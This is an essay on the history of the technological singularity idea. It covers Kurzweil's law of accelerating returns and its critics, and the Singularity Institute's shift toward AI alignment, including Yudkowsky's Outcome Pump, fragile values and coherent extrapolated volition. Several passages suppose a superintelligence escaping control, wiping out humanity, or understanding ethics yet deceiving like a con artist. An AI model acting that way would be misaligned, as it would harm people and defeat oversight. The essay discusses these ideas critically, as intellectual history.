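AI progress up to 2026 has looked more like a soft takeoff than the abrupt one Vinge thought more likely in 1998. He wrote in the slides that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. They have disagreed about this since technology executives began quoting him and announcing that the singularity was under way, but the same disagreement could last for years even if no singularity were happening.

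## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its critics

While Vinge was limiting himself to claims he could defend, Ray Kurzweil was plotting the singularity on charts. Kurzweil had developed a reading machine for the blind, a music synthesizer and early speech-recognition software. He began modeling technology trends in the 1970s because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing, even when they work. He presented the result as the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and all his later forecasts are based on it.

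### How the law works

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil derived the law from a broader "law of time and chaos", which holds that the time between important events grows longer when chaos increases, as in an ageing body, and shorter when order increases, as in evolution. He defined order as how well information fits a purpose, which for a living thing is survival.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explained the acceleration by two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and people, which speeds its progress further. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applied the law to cells and brains as well as to chips.

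Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argued that a new method then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher level, so that overall growth is exponential. If each method multiplies computing power a thousandfold over twenty years, three in a row multiply it a billionfold over sixty. Growth stays exponential only if each new method arrives on time and has as much room to improve as the one before. Kurzweil's main evidence that new methods will arrive is that computing had already moved to a new one at least four times.

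Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They ran from electromechanical census machines through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, and the trend continued across all five methods. In his account, Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next. Manufacturers have since begun to stack chips in layers, but the chips are still silicon.

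### The equations behind the curve

The plot of the 49 machines also curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called this "double" exponential growth and derived it in an appendix.

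Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so that W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t).

This is the first feedback loop, and it gives ordinary exponential growth. For the second, he let N be the resources that people devote to computing and assumed that N also grows exponentially, as c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

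dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W, so that W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)].

The growth rate now rises exponentially, but W remains finite at every date. Kurzweil considered hyperbolic equations, such as dW/dt = W², but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He acknowledged that his singularity is therefore not a mathematical one.

The model's weak point is its assumption that N, the spending on computers, grows exponentially, because that spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Prices since 2005 suggest that the second level of growth had faded. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data predicts that computing power per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he put the actual gain at about 11,200-fold, a doubling every sixteen months. He described the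 trend from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates fast but ordinary exponential growth.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It comes from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He did not show the sum, but the figure matches a count in which each decade runs at the rate it reaches at its end:

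10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If each decade runs at its opening rate, the total is 10,230 years. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800. Kurzweil also wrote that the twentieth century had achieved only about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure matches counting each decade at its closing rate, since 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) is almost exactly 20. His claim that the new century would bring a thousand times as much change as the old one does not depend on the method, because ten doublings always multiply by 1,024.

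Kurzweil's estimate of progress in the twenty-first century depends far more on the doubling time than on the method of counting. In a note to the 2005 book, he derived the doubling time from how long new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Adoption time fell by 7.4 per cent a year between the mobile phone and the Web, which halves it in about nine years, but by an average of only 1.6 per cent a year between radio and the Web. If the slower rate continues, the continuous sum for the century is about 250 years of progress instead of many thousands.

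Kurzweil had a reason to prefer the faster rate, since adoption times had fallen faster with nearly every invention on his list, but the famous number still depends on a single pair of products. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, provides a later test. About a quarter of American adults had used it by early 2024. For a 2022 release, the faster rate implies an adoption time of about eight months and the slower rate about four years, so ChatGPT's adoption time falls between the two. Adoption is also a strange measure of progress, because a website that runs on phones people already own can spread much faster than a telephone network.

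Kurzweil used the same arithmetic to forecast when self-replicating nanomachines would arrive. A Nobel laureate on a panel had dismissed fears of them by saying that nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at the current rate, but calculated that this progress would take only 25 calendar years (the continuous sum gives 30). That would have put their arrival in about 2025, but nobody has built one.

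### From Vinge's break to a merger

In 2001 Kurzweil kept the drama of Vinge's singularity, defining it as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". But he said the rupture would exist only from the viewpoint of people who had not enhanced their minds. He compared the singularity to the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, but an exponential has no such part, because how steep it looks depends on the scale of the graph.

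The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", arguing that someone standing anywhere on an exponential curve would see an explosion just ahead. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. This is a fair defence of the metaphor, but it doesn't explain why the horizon should lie at one date and not another.

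Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI depends on forecasts about both hardware and neuroscience. He estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected reverse engineering of the brain to provide the software by the mid-2020s. Together, the hardware and software would let a computer pass the Turing test by the end of the decade, meaning that it would be indistinguishable from a person in conversation.

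Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. He assumed that in the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as all human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the power of all human brains annually, which he judged a profound enough change to count as the singularity. The formula in his appendix, however, reaches the thousand-dollar price only in 2049. The research group AI Impacts saw no clear reason to choose a billion as the threshold, and asked why the events he predicted for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. A different threshold could move the date by a decade or more.

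Kurzweil also changed who would become superintelligent. He expected people to merge with the machines, although he opened one section with Vinge's warning of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would connect its neurons to computers, and the artificial part of each mind would keep doubling in power while the biological part stayed the same. Kurzweil used recursive self-improvement to explain how progress could continue once it became too fast for unaided people. He thought machines that redesign themselves would keep progress on its existing curve, whereas Good and Vinge expected them to break it.

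Human values were much safer in Kurzweil's account than in Vinge's essay. Kurzweil wrote that civilization would remain human, because the defining human quality is the drive to go beyond present limits. Almost no enhancement could make people less human under that definition, so the reassurance follows from how he defined the word. It will not convince anyone who thinks mortality or a shared biology matters to being human. In his account, people who declined enhancement would have superhuman machines as devoted servants, and serving them would take only a trivial share of the machines' intelligence.

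Kurzweil raises the obvious worry himself, in an imaginary conversation in the book. A woman named Molly fears that she will end up as a revered pet, and the machine-breaking weaver Ned Ludd agrees. Kurzweil replies that future minds will preserve their biological heritage, much as people today try to preserve the rain forest. Molly does not find the comparison comforting. His reply depends on the new minds caring about their origins, which Vinge had doubted.

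Newspapers adopted the version of the idea in which humans merge with machines on a predicted date, as in the Los Angeles Times' 2006 review, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. Kurzweil's charts put some people off. In an online *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a reader begins by recalling finding the singularity in a list of pseudosciences, on a Wikipedia page full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. The reader dismissed the idea but still believed that people could build AI and that it would have profound effects.

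### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates but now described the singularity as the expansion of the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He called the word a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a change. In 2001 he had applied the law to all technology and to any true evolutionary process. He now stated it more narrowly, as the tendency of information technologies to become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

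Kurzweil also lowered his forecast of how much merging with machines would increase human intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, reports that he had repeatedly predicted a billionfold increase by 2045. In his 2024 book he wrote of extending minds "many millions-fold". He also admitted that human survival would be in question if people failed to manage the new technologies, but he remained optimistic that they would succeed.

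Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* found that his tone and expectations had hardly changed in twenty years. *The Prophet*, a review in the New Republic, complained that his singularity was "somewhat hard to pin down by design". This is a little unfair to his forecasts of human-level AI, which give a year and a test, but it fits the singularity he predicted for 2045. The price of computing is the only thing Kurzweil named that a reader in that year could measure to settle whether it had happened.

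### Bill Joy accepts the forecast and rejects the conclusion

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed Kurzweil's forecasts and became one of his most serious critics. The two met in a hotel bar at a technology conference in 1998, and Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the anti-technology terrorist known as the Unabomber, on how people might drift into dependence on machines they could no longer switch off. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in his reasoning.

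In April 2000 Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He had once expected progress in chips to stall around 2010, but molecular electronics had convinced him that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics worried him most because their products might copy themselves, allowing the harm from a single mistake to multiply. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas small groups with the necessary knowledge might be able to use these technologies to cause mass destruction.

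Joy proposed relinquishment, or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents and suggested that scientists and engineers adopt a strong code of conduct. He valued open inquiry highly, but thought people had to reconsider even that if it endangered everyone. Vinge had treated competition as nearly impossible to stop, whereas Joy treated it as a choice for which engineers were responsible. This moved the argument from when machines would surpass people to what people should refuse to build.

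Kurzweil wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technologies were feasible, but objected to relinquishment. In the 2005 book he argued that a broad ban would require something close to a totalitarian state, deprive people of cures and drive the research underground. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate on their own in nature, along with heavy investment in defences. The two men disagreed less than their reputations as optimist and pessimist suggest. In October 2005 they jointly wrote in the *New York Times* to criticize the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

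The main question is whether defence can keep up with attack. Kurzweil's favourite example was computer viruses, which defenders have contained without banning software. Joy could answer that a network recovers from a computer virus in days, but a population might not recover from a biological one. In a comment on the 2005 book, which the publisher printed among the endorsements, Joy still asked for a dialogue about the balance of promise and peril.

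### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also charted major events in history, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. To show that he had not chosen events to fit the line, Kurzweil added a version with fifteen lists from different sources, and another with 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had distilled from 203 events.

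The lists are less independent than they appear. Two of the fifteen carry Modis's name, and Kurzweil wrote in his notes that Modis had supplied the exact dates for three more. Even fully independent lists could share a bias towards recent events, which people remember in more detail. An encyclopedia editor may well count the telephone and the computer as separate milestones while compressing a hundred million years of evolution into one. Combining the lists averages out each compiler's quirks, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. Modis himself had warned of a related problem with his method, which treated all milestones as equally important.

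The line also fits badly with Kurzweil's equations. The gap between the first life and complex cells was two billion years, about half of the four billion years since life began. The gap between the personal computer and the Web was fourteen years, about half of the time from the personal computer to 2005. If each gap is half of the time remaining until the present, infinitely many milestones must occur before the present. This is hyperbolic growth, with its singularity at the date of the chart. A chart drawn in 1900 with the same proportions would have put the singularity in 1900. Kurzweil rejected this kind of growth in his appendix, so the chart can support acceleration in a loose sense but not a date of 2045.

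Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. In "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", a chapter in the volume that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited as *Singularity Hypotheses*, he argued that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, follows

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M),

where M is the ceiling. When x is 1 per cent of M, its percentage growth rate is only 1 per cent lower than that of a pure exponential, and nobody could tell the two apart from noisy data. When the shortfall reaches 10 per cent, x is already a tenth of the way to the ceiling. By the time anyone notices the bend, then, only about a factor of ten remains. Modis thought that the rate of change had reached roughly its peak, and that people born in the baby boom would have seen more change than any generation before or after them.

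Kurzweil's answer is that his law already accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and claims only that the series of technologies continues. He placed the ultimate limits on computation at least a century away. Modis replies that the series is itself a growth process and should have a ceiling too. Both positions are coherent, and the growth so far can't show which is right, because the curve looks the same in either case until it bends. A physical estimate of the ceiling would help more. The known limits for computing are very far above present machines, but nobody knows how to calculate a limit for "complexity" or "change" in general.

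Kurzweil's and Modis's forecasts have fared about equally badly. Modis calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the twentieth century, but there was no sign of that. He also thought that the internet had stopped growing for the time being, but the number of users has more than doubled since 2012.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the date of 2045 in *Technology Review*. They granted that hardware might keep improving. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI also needs software, which could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves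 thought all three unlikely by 2045.

Their main reason was a "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the structure of the brain "is getting harder" to understand as researchers learn more about it, because each closer look reveals more variation. Faster computers do not remove this difficulty, so hardware can improve exponentially while theory advances slowly. This challenges the step from V to W in Kurzweil's model, where more computing power automatically produces more knowledge.

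Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title the article mocked. He argued that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complex, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes after compression, and roughly half of that concerns the brain. Large parts of the brain repeat the same basic structures many times. The argument limits how long the genetic instructions can be, but even short instructions can be very hard to infer from the finished brain, especially when cells and experience do much to shape it. Kurzweil's stronger example was IBM's Watson, which had just won *Jeopardy!* using knowledge drawn from natural-language documents.

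The transhumanist writer Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned whether builders need to understand what they are building. He thought that scanning would let people simulate a brain they could not explain. Events have supported his general point, though not through scanning. Engineers trained large neural networks on text, images and computer code, and the networks gained broad abilities that the engineers still cannot fully explain. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience correctly, but AI developed by a different method.

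Kurzweil only partly foresaw how AI would develop. He called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling route, and expected neuroscientists to understand all its regions in detail by about 2025, but they still do not. In his 2001 essay, however, he had also suggested training massively parallel neural networks to understand language, then having them read all of the world's literature. This roughly describes how developers began building language models nearly two decades later.

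### Nordhaus looks for the singularity in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what a singularity would look like in economic statistics. He defined it as a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate without limit. Whether this could happen depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If a meal needs one recipe and one kilo of food, free recipes do little to increase the number of meals, because the amount of food limits it. If better information could replace more and more of the food, cheap computing would eventually raise growth across the whole economy.

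The same applies in production. When computers replace workers easily and keep getting cheaper, firms use ever more of them and the owners of capital receive nearly all income. Output no longer depends on the supply of workers, so its growth can accelerate. In this model, wages also rise quickly because total output grows fast, even as labour's share of income falls. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests of whether this has begun.

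| Measure | If a singularity is approaching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100 per cent | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Information technology's share of capital | Approaches 100 per cent | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | No general acceleration |
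| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Not rising |
| Wage growth | Accelerates | Slowing |

In a seventh test, Nordhaus asked whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest, and found no general tendency to do so. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the final version (Nordhaus 2021).

These tests are better than arguments about milestones, because Nordhaus stated in advance which numbers would change his mind. They detect a gradual approach better than a sudden one, since machines leave little trace in the data until they can replace most workers. A participant in the forum's discussion of the paper compared it with a simpler model by the researcher David Roodman, who fitted a growth curve to twelve thousand years of world output and projected explosive growth around the middle of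 this century. Roodman's method has the same weakness as the 1960 population equation, and Nordhaus's relies on a few decades of data from before capable AI existed. In late 2026 American productivity was still growing at an ordinary pace, and workers still received about half of national income, so Nordhaus's main tests would give a similar answer.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil has long advertised his record of predictions. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reported his claim that 86 per cent of 147 predictions had come true. He graded them himself and counted some as "essentially correct" that others would not. For 2009, he had predicted that computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto the retina. When the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade his 1999 book's predictions for 2019, they judged most of them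 false.

The forecast of human-level AI has done much better than that record would suggest. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were less dependable at seeing and at handling objects, so they did not yet meet Kurzweil's strictest standard, an AI that can do everything any person can. With three years left, 2029 looks like a reasonable forecast. Kurzweil has also bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that make the Turing test much harder than the usual short chat.

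It is less clear how much credit the law deserves. Neural networks did need the cheap computing it predicted. But the computing power behind the largest models grew by a factor of four or five a year for more than a decade, far faster than prices fell, because companies spent much more money. This increased spending resembles Kurzweil's second feedback loop, but its effect appears in total computing power instead of the price. The software arrived close to his schedule by a route he had considered less promising, so his 2029 forecast was good but is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

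His forecasts about bodies, brains and material goods have lagged far behind.

| Forecast | Expected date | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanorobots that scan the brain from inside | By 2030 | No working device |
| Brains connected to the cloud to extend thought | 2030s | Implants help some paralysed patients to communicate |
| Medicine adds a year of life expectancy every year | Around 2030 | Gains are a few months a year at best |
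| Vertical farms make food very cheap | Late 2020s | Several leading companies have gone bankrupt |

In 2023, two research groups used brain implants to decode attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. These implants read signals from the brain, but the merger Kurzweil predicts requires devices that add to a healthy person's thinking, and nobody has shown how to do that.

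At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years, drugs would let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten years. Effective weight-loss drugs became common only in the 2020s, and they work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil's estimate was too early, although Watson's may still prove too late. Drugs must go through years of human trials, which faster computers do not shorten.

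This difference in speed is a problem for the merger. Kurzweil's reassurance that AI will be an extension of people depends on brain interfaces arriving soon enough to keep up with AI. If human-level AI comes on his schedule and the interfaces do not, people with ordinary brains will face separate and more capable machines, which is the situation Vinge warned about in 1993.

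## The Singularity Institute: from hastening the singularity to AI alignment

Some younger transhumanists thought somebody would have to build the singularity rather than wait for it to arrive on Kurzweil's schedule. In 2000 they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build it. Within a few years the institute was warning that a carelessly built superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and in 2013 it removed "singularity" from its name.

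### From believers to activists

The word "singularitarian" came from Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, whose mailing list later hosted the 1998 debate about Vinge. The Observer (1995) gave his name as an example of the group's habit of taking upbeat new names as a first step towards self-transformation. In 1991 Plus defined a singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity, so arguing for the idea was enough to qualify.

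Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would do something about the singularity. According to a remark of his reproduced on the Alignment Forum, he asked Plus for ownership of the term "singularitarian" and got it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000), then twenty, redefined a singularitarian as someone who considers the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works towards it. Singularitarians also had to treat the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, and they had to want it for everyone. Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not count. Yudkowsky compared this to libertarians having to want liberty for other people too.

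Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come "as fast as possible". He reasoned that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence had better come first because it could at least have a conscience. He expected nanotechnology to cause a short, planet-wide war, which set a deadline for building superintelligence. He also saw the deaths of 150,000 people every day as a reason not to delay. Yet he opposed any ban on nanotechnology, because he thought it would leave the research to rogue states and terrorists, and that legislators who had regulated one such technology would go on to regulate AI.

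On the same day, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed starting an AI industry with open-source software. His announcement of the plan, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date. He founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, and by September he had declared much of the plan obsolete. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms until 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The institute planned to bring about the singularity by building this AI itself, but making the AI friendly became its main concern.

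### Why superintelligence would not be good by default

As a teenager, Yudkowsky had been sure that a superintelligence would be good. He later explained that he had needed intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, so superintelligence seemed bound to bring "supermorality". In 1997 he added an argument that there was no reason to wait. If some things are truly right, he reasoned, a superintelligence would discover them and do them. If nothing is, it wouldn't matter what the machine did, even if it killed everyone. He criticized this argument eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

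The first half of the argument fails because a mind can know what is right without doing it. A machine could understand human ethics and still pursue something else, just as a con artist understands honesty but deceives people. The second half fails because things can matter without a cosmic standard, since people would still care whether their children live.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief in stages. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he still thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical, but he had begun to work on the morality of machines as a precaution. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that the important thing was that he was at last thinking about the problem technically, and that his reasons for starting hardly mattered.

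Yudkowsky abandoned the belief some time after 2002, while writing a science-fiction story about a device that makes a chosen outcome happen. He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the device gave him a third example, after human intelligence and natural selection, of something that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. The device does this without having a mind. Being good at bringing about an outcome does not improve the choice of outcome. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

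Yudkowsky then reconsidered an AI he had designed in 1997 to discover the meaning of life and, until it did, to gather whatever would be useful for any goal. He now saw that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of Yudkowsky's wider argument, went through its premises one by one and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

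The change of mind also reversed the case for haste. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. If the singularity would put an end to death, someone certain of a good outcome should therefore hurry. But about six billion people were alive in 2000, so if researchers could use the year to raise everyone's chance of surviving the singularity by one percentage point, the delay would save about 60 million lives on average. Even modest doubts about the outcome are therefore a reason to consider waiting.

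### Human values as a technical problem

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky separated the problem of building a mind from the problem of making it benevolent, and set out to design an AI whose goals would stay benevolent without a fixed list of commands. He hoped it would become at least as good at moral philosophy as people are, so that it could correct its programmers' mistakes.

In a 2007 essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", he used the device from his story to show why a simple goal is dangerous. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome you specify occurs. It cannot take instructions in English, so you specify a large distance between your mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far away. If you add that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible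 burns. If you add that she must be unhurt, the device might save her in a way that kills the firefighters. A human rescuer would take all these conditions for granted, but the device applies only those you specify.

Yudkowsky concluded that human values are too complex for any short rule to capture. In 2009 he argued that they are also fragile, so leaving out a single element could destroy most of what people care about. His example was a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

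A small calculation shows when this is true. Suppose that a machine divides 100 units of resources between x, which its goal includes, and y, which its goal omits. If people value the product of the two, the best division is 50 and 50, with a value of 2,500. A weak machine that shifts the balance to 55 and 45 lowers the value to 2,475, a loss of 1 per cent that people might not notice. A powerful machine puts all 100 units into x, and the value falls to zero. But if people value the sum of x and y, every division is worth 100 and the omission does no harm. Values are therefore fragile to the extent that one good cannot make up for the loss of another, which is more plausible for survival and freedom than for two kinds of entertainment.

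Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and the institute's former director of research, was one of the sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he objected to the view that advanced AI without a proof of safety would almost certainly end the human race. He complained that he could not find a clear argument for this view and had to construct one himself. The argument seemed to rely on the idea that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be hostile or indifferent. But nobody picks minds at random, and Goertzel thought a machine that people had built and taught would probably absorb many of their values.

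Language models have since given him some support. They learned what people care about from human writing, including that people get bored, without anyone writing out a list. Yudkowsky replies that a machine can know what people value without valuing it, a possibility his own 1997 argument overlooked.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

If programmers could not write down human values, an AI might work them out. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed giving it the goal of carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He explained volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B goes against his request but gives him what he would have asked for if he had known more.

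The AI would do the same for everyone alive. It would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. It would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky listed three reasons for it to hold back: the extrapolation might lead in many directions, the wishes might conflict, or the result might be too remote for people today to recognize as their own. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

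He preferred this to programming the values of his own time because those values might be wrong. An AI loyal to the values of ancient Athens would have preserved slavery. The proposal allowed for moral progress, and the first AI could hand over control to a better arrangement if people would want that.

#### Whose wishes would count?

In 2008, commenters on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* raised most of the main objections. One asked how an AI could please both capitalists and communists, or both technophiles and Luddites, and who would count as human once technology had blurred the boundaries. Yudkowsky answered, in the discussion of another essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, that including everyone was his attempt to be fair. He argued that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is acting on personal values, but is still not on the same moral level as someone who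 takes the whole pie.

This is a good answer to the charge that he would impose his own tastes on the world, but it does not settle whose wishes should count. The proposal counted only those of living people, so animals and future generations would benefit only if living people, once better informed, cared about them.

#### Would the wishes agree?

A commenter defended the proposal by suggesting that most disagreements about the future come from differences in culture and information, and would shrink as people learned more. Nobody can test this, and some disagreements may go deeper, such as how much a person owes to relatives compared with strangers. If people's extrapolated wishes often conflicted, the AI would do very little, which would be safe in itself but would leave the world unprotected against a more dangerous AI. If the AI required less agreement, it could do more but would override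 more people.

#### Could anyone build it in time?

Shane Legg, who two years later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the plan had its steps in the wrong order. He argued that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would lose the race and have no effect on the future. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if its safety could not be guaranteed. Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing is the AI's whole task, so engineers cannot add Friendliness as a module. He also thought researchers could see the problem clearly only if they ignored their rivals and the time pressure.

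Legg was right about the order of events. Companies built general-purpose models first and worked on alignment as they went, mostly by training them on human judgements and written principles. Another commenter had asked for a formal definition of "Friendly", and nobody has yet turned coherent extrapolated volition into a procedure a computer could run. This shows that Yudkowsky's approach was too slow to be tried, but not that Legg's is safe.

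Others thought the goal itself was wrong. A commenter quoted Moravec, who had found it absurd that machines millions of times more intelligent than humans would exist only to keep humans in luxury. A defender answered that creating a being with certain desires and letting it follow them is not slavery. The critic replied that breeding people to want to be servants would still be wrong. That comparison with people is only as strong as the case that such a machine would have interests of its own.

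### The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

Most outsiders knew the institute through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it launched with Kurzweil in 2006, rather than through this technical work. The investor Peter Thiel, who had matched up to $100,000 in donations the previous winter, supported the summits and spoke at several. Reported attendance ranged from several hundred to more than a thousand.

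| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | Kurzweil; the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter; the environmental writer Bill McKibben |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | The roboticist Rodney Brooks; Google's research director, Peter Norvig |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Vinge; Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | The philosopher David Chalmers; the physicist Stephen Wolfram |
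| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; the professional sceptic James Randi |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Kurzweil; the quiz champion Ken Jennings |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker; the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell |

The organizers invited sceptics from the start. At Stanford, Hofstadter doubted Kurzweil's scenario but asked why so few scientists were examining it seriously, and McKibben opposed any redesign of human beings. In 2012, Mitchell spoke about how far AI was from understanding meaning, and Stuart Armstrong spoke about how poor AI predictions had been.

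The blogger Renee Blodgett, who had attended since the early days, reported on the 2012 summit for We Blog the World. She enjoyed the debate and the company of great minds, and took notes on Pinker's history of violence and the animal scientist Temple Grandin's account of different kinds of thinkers. But she found that love, emotion and intuition were often missing from the discussion. She thought the real question was what the builders of the new era intended for the technology and for humanity. The hosts had worked on almost exactly that question for a decade, but she mentioned Yudkowsky only in passing, as a theorist of the singularity.

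Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, explained why in *The Singularity Wars*. The summits brought in "geek heroes" whose presence on stage made the institute look serious, but they spoke about whatever interested them. Even the institute's own speakers often strayed from the intelligence explosion. One reader had found it bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute, and was delighted when it gave up the summit.

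The summits brought the institute attention and useful contacts. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) noted that several people had asked the charity evaluator for its view of the institute. Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 summit to approach Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. The summit's organizers feared a race to build AI, and DeepMind became one of the leading competitors in that race.

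### Giving up the word

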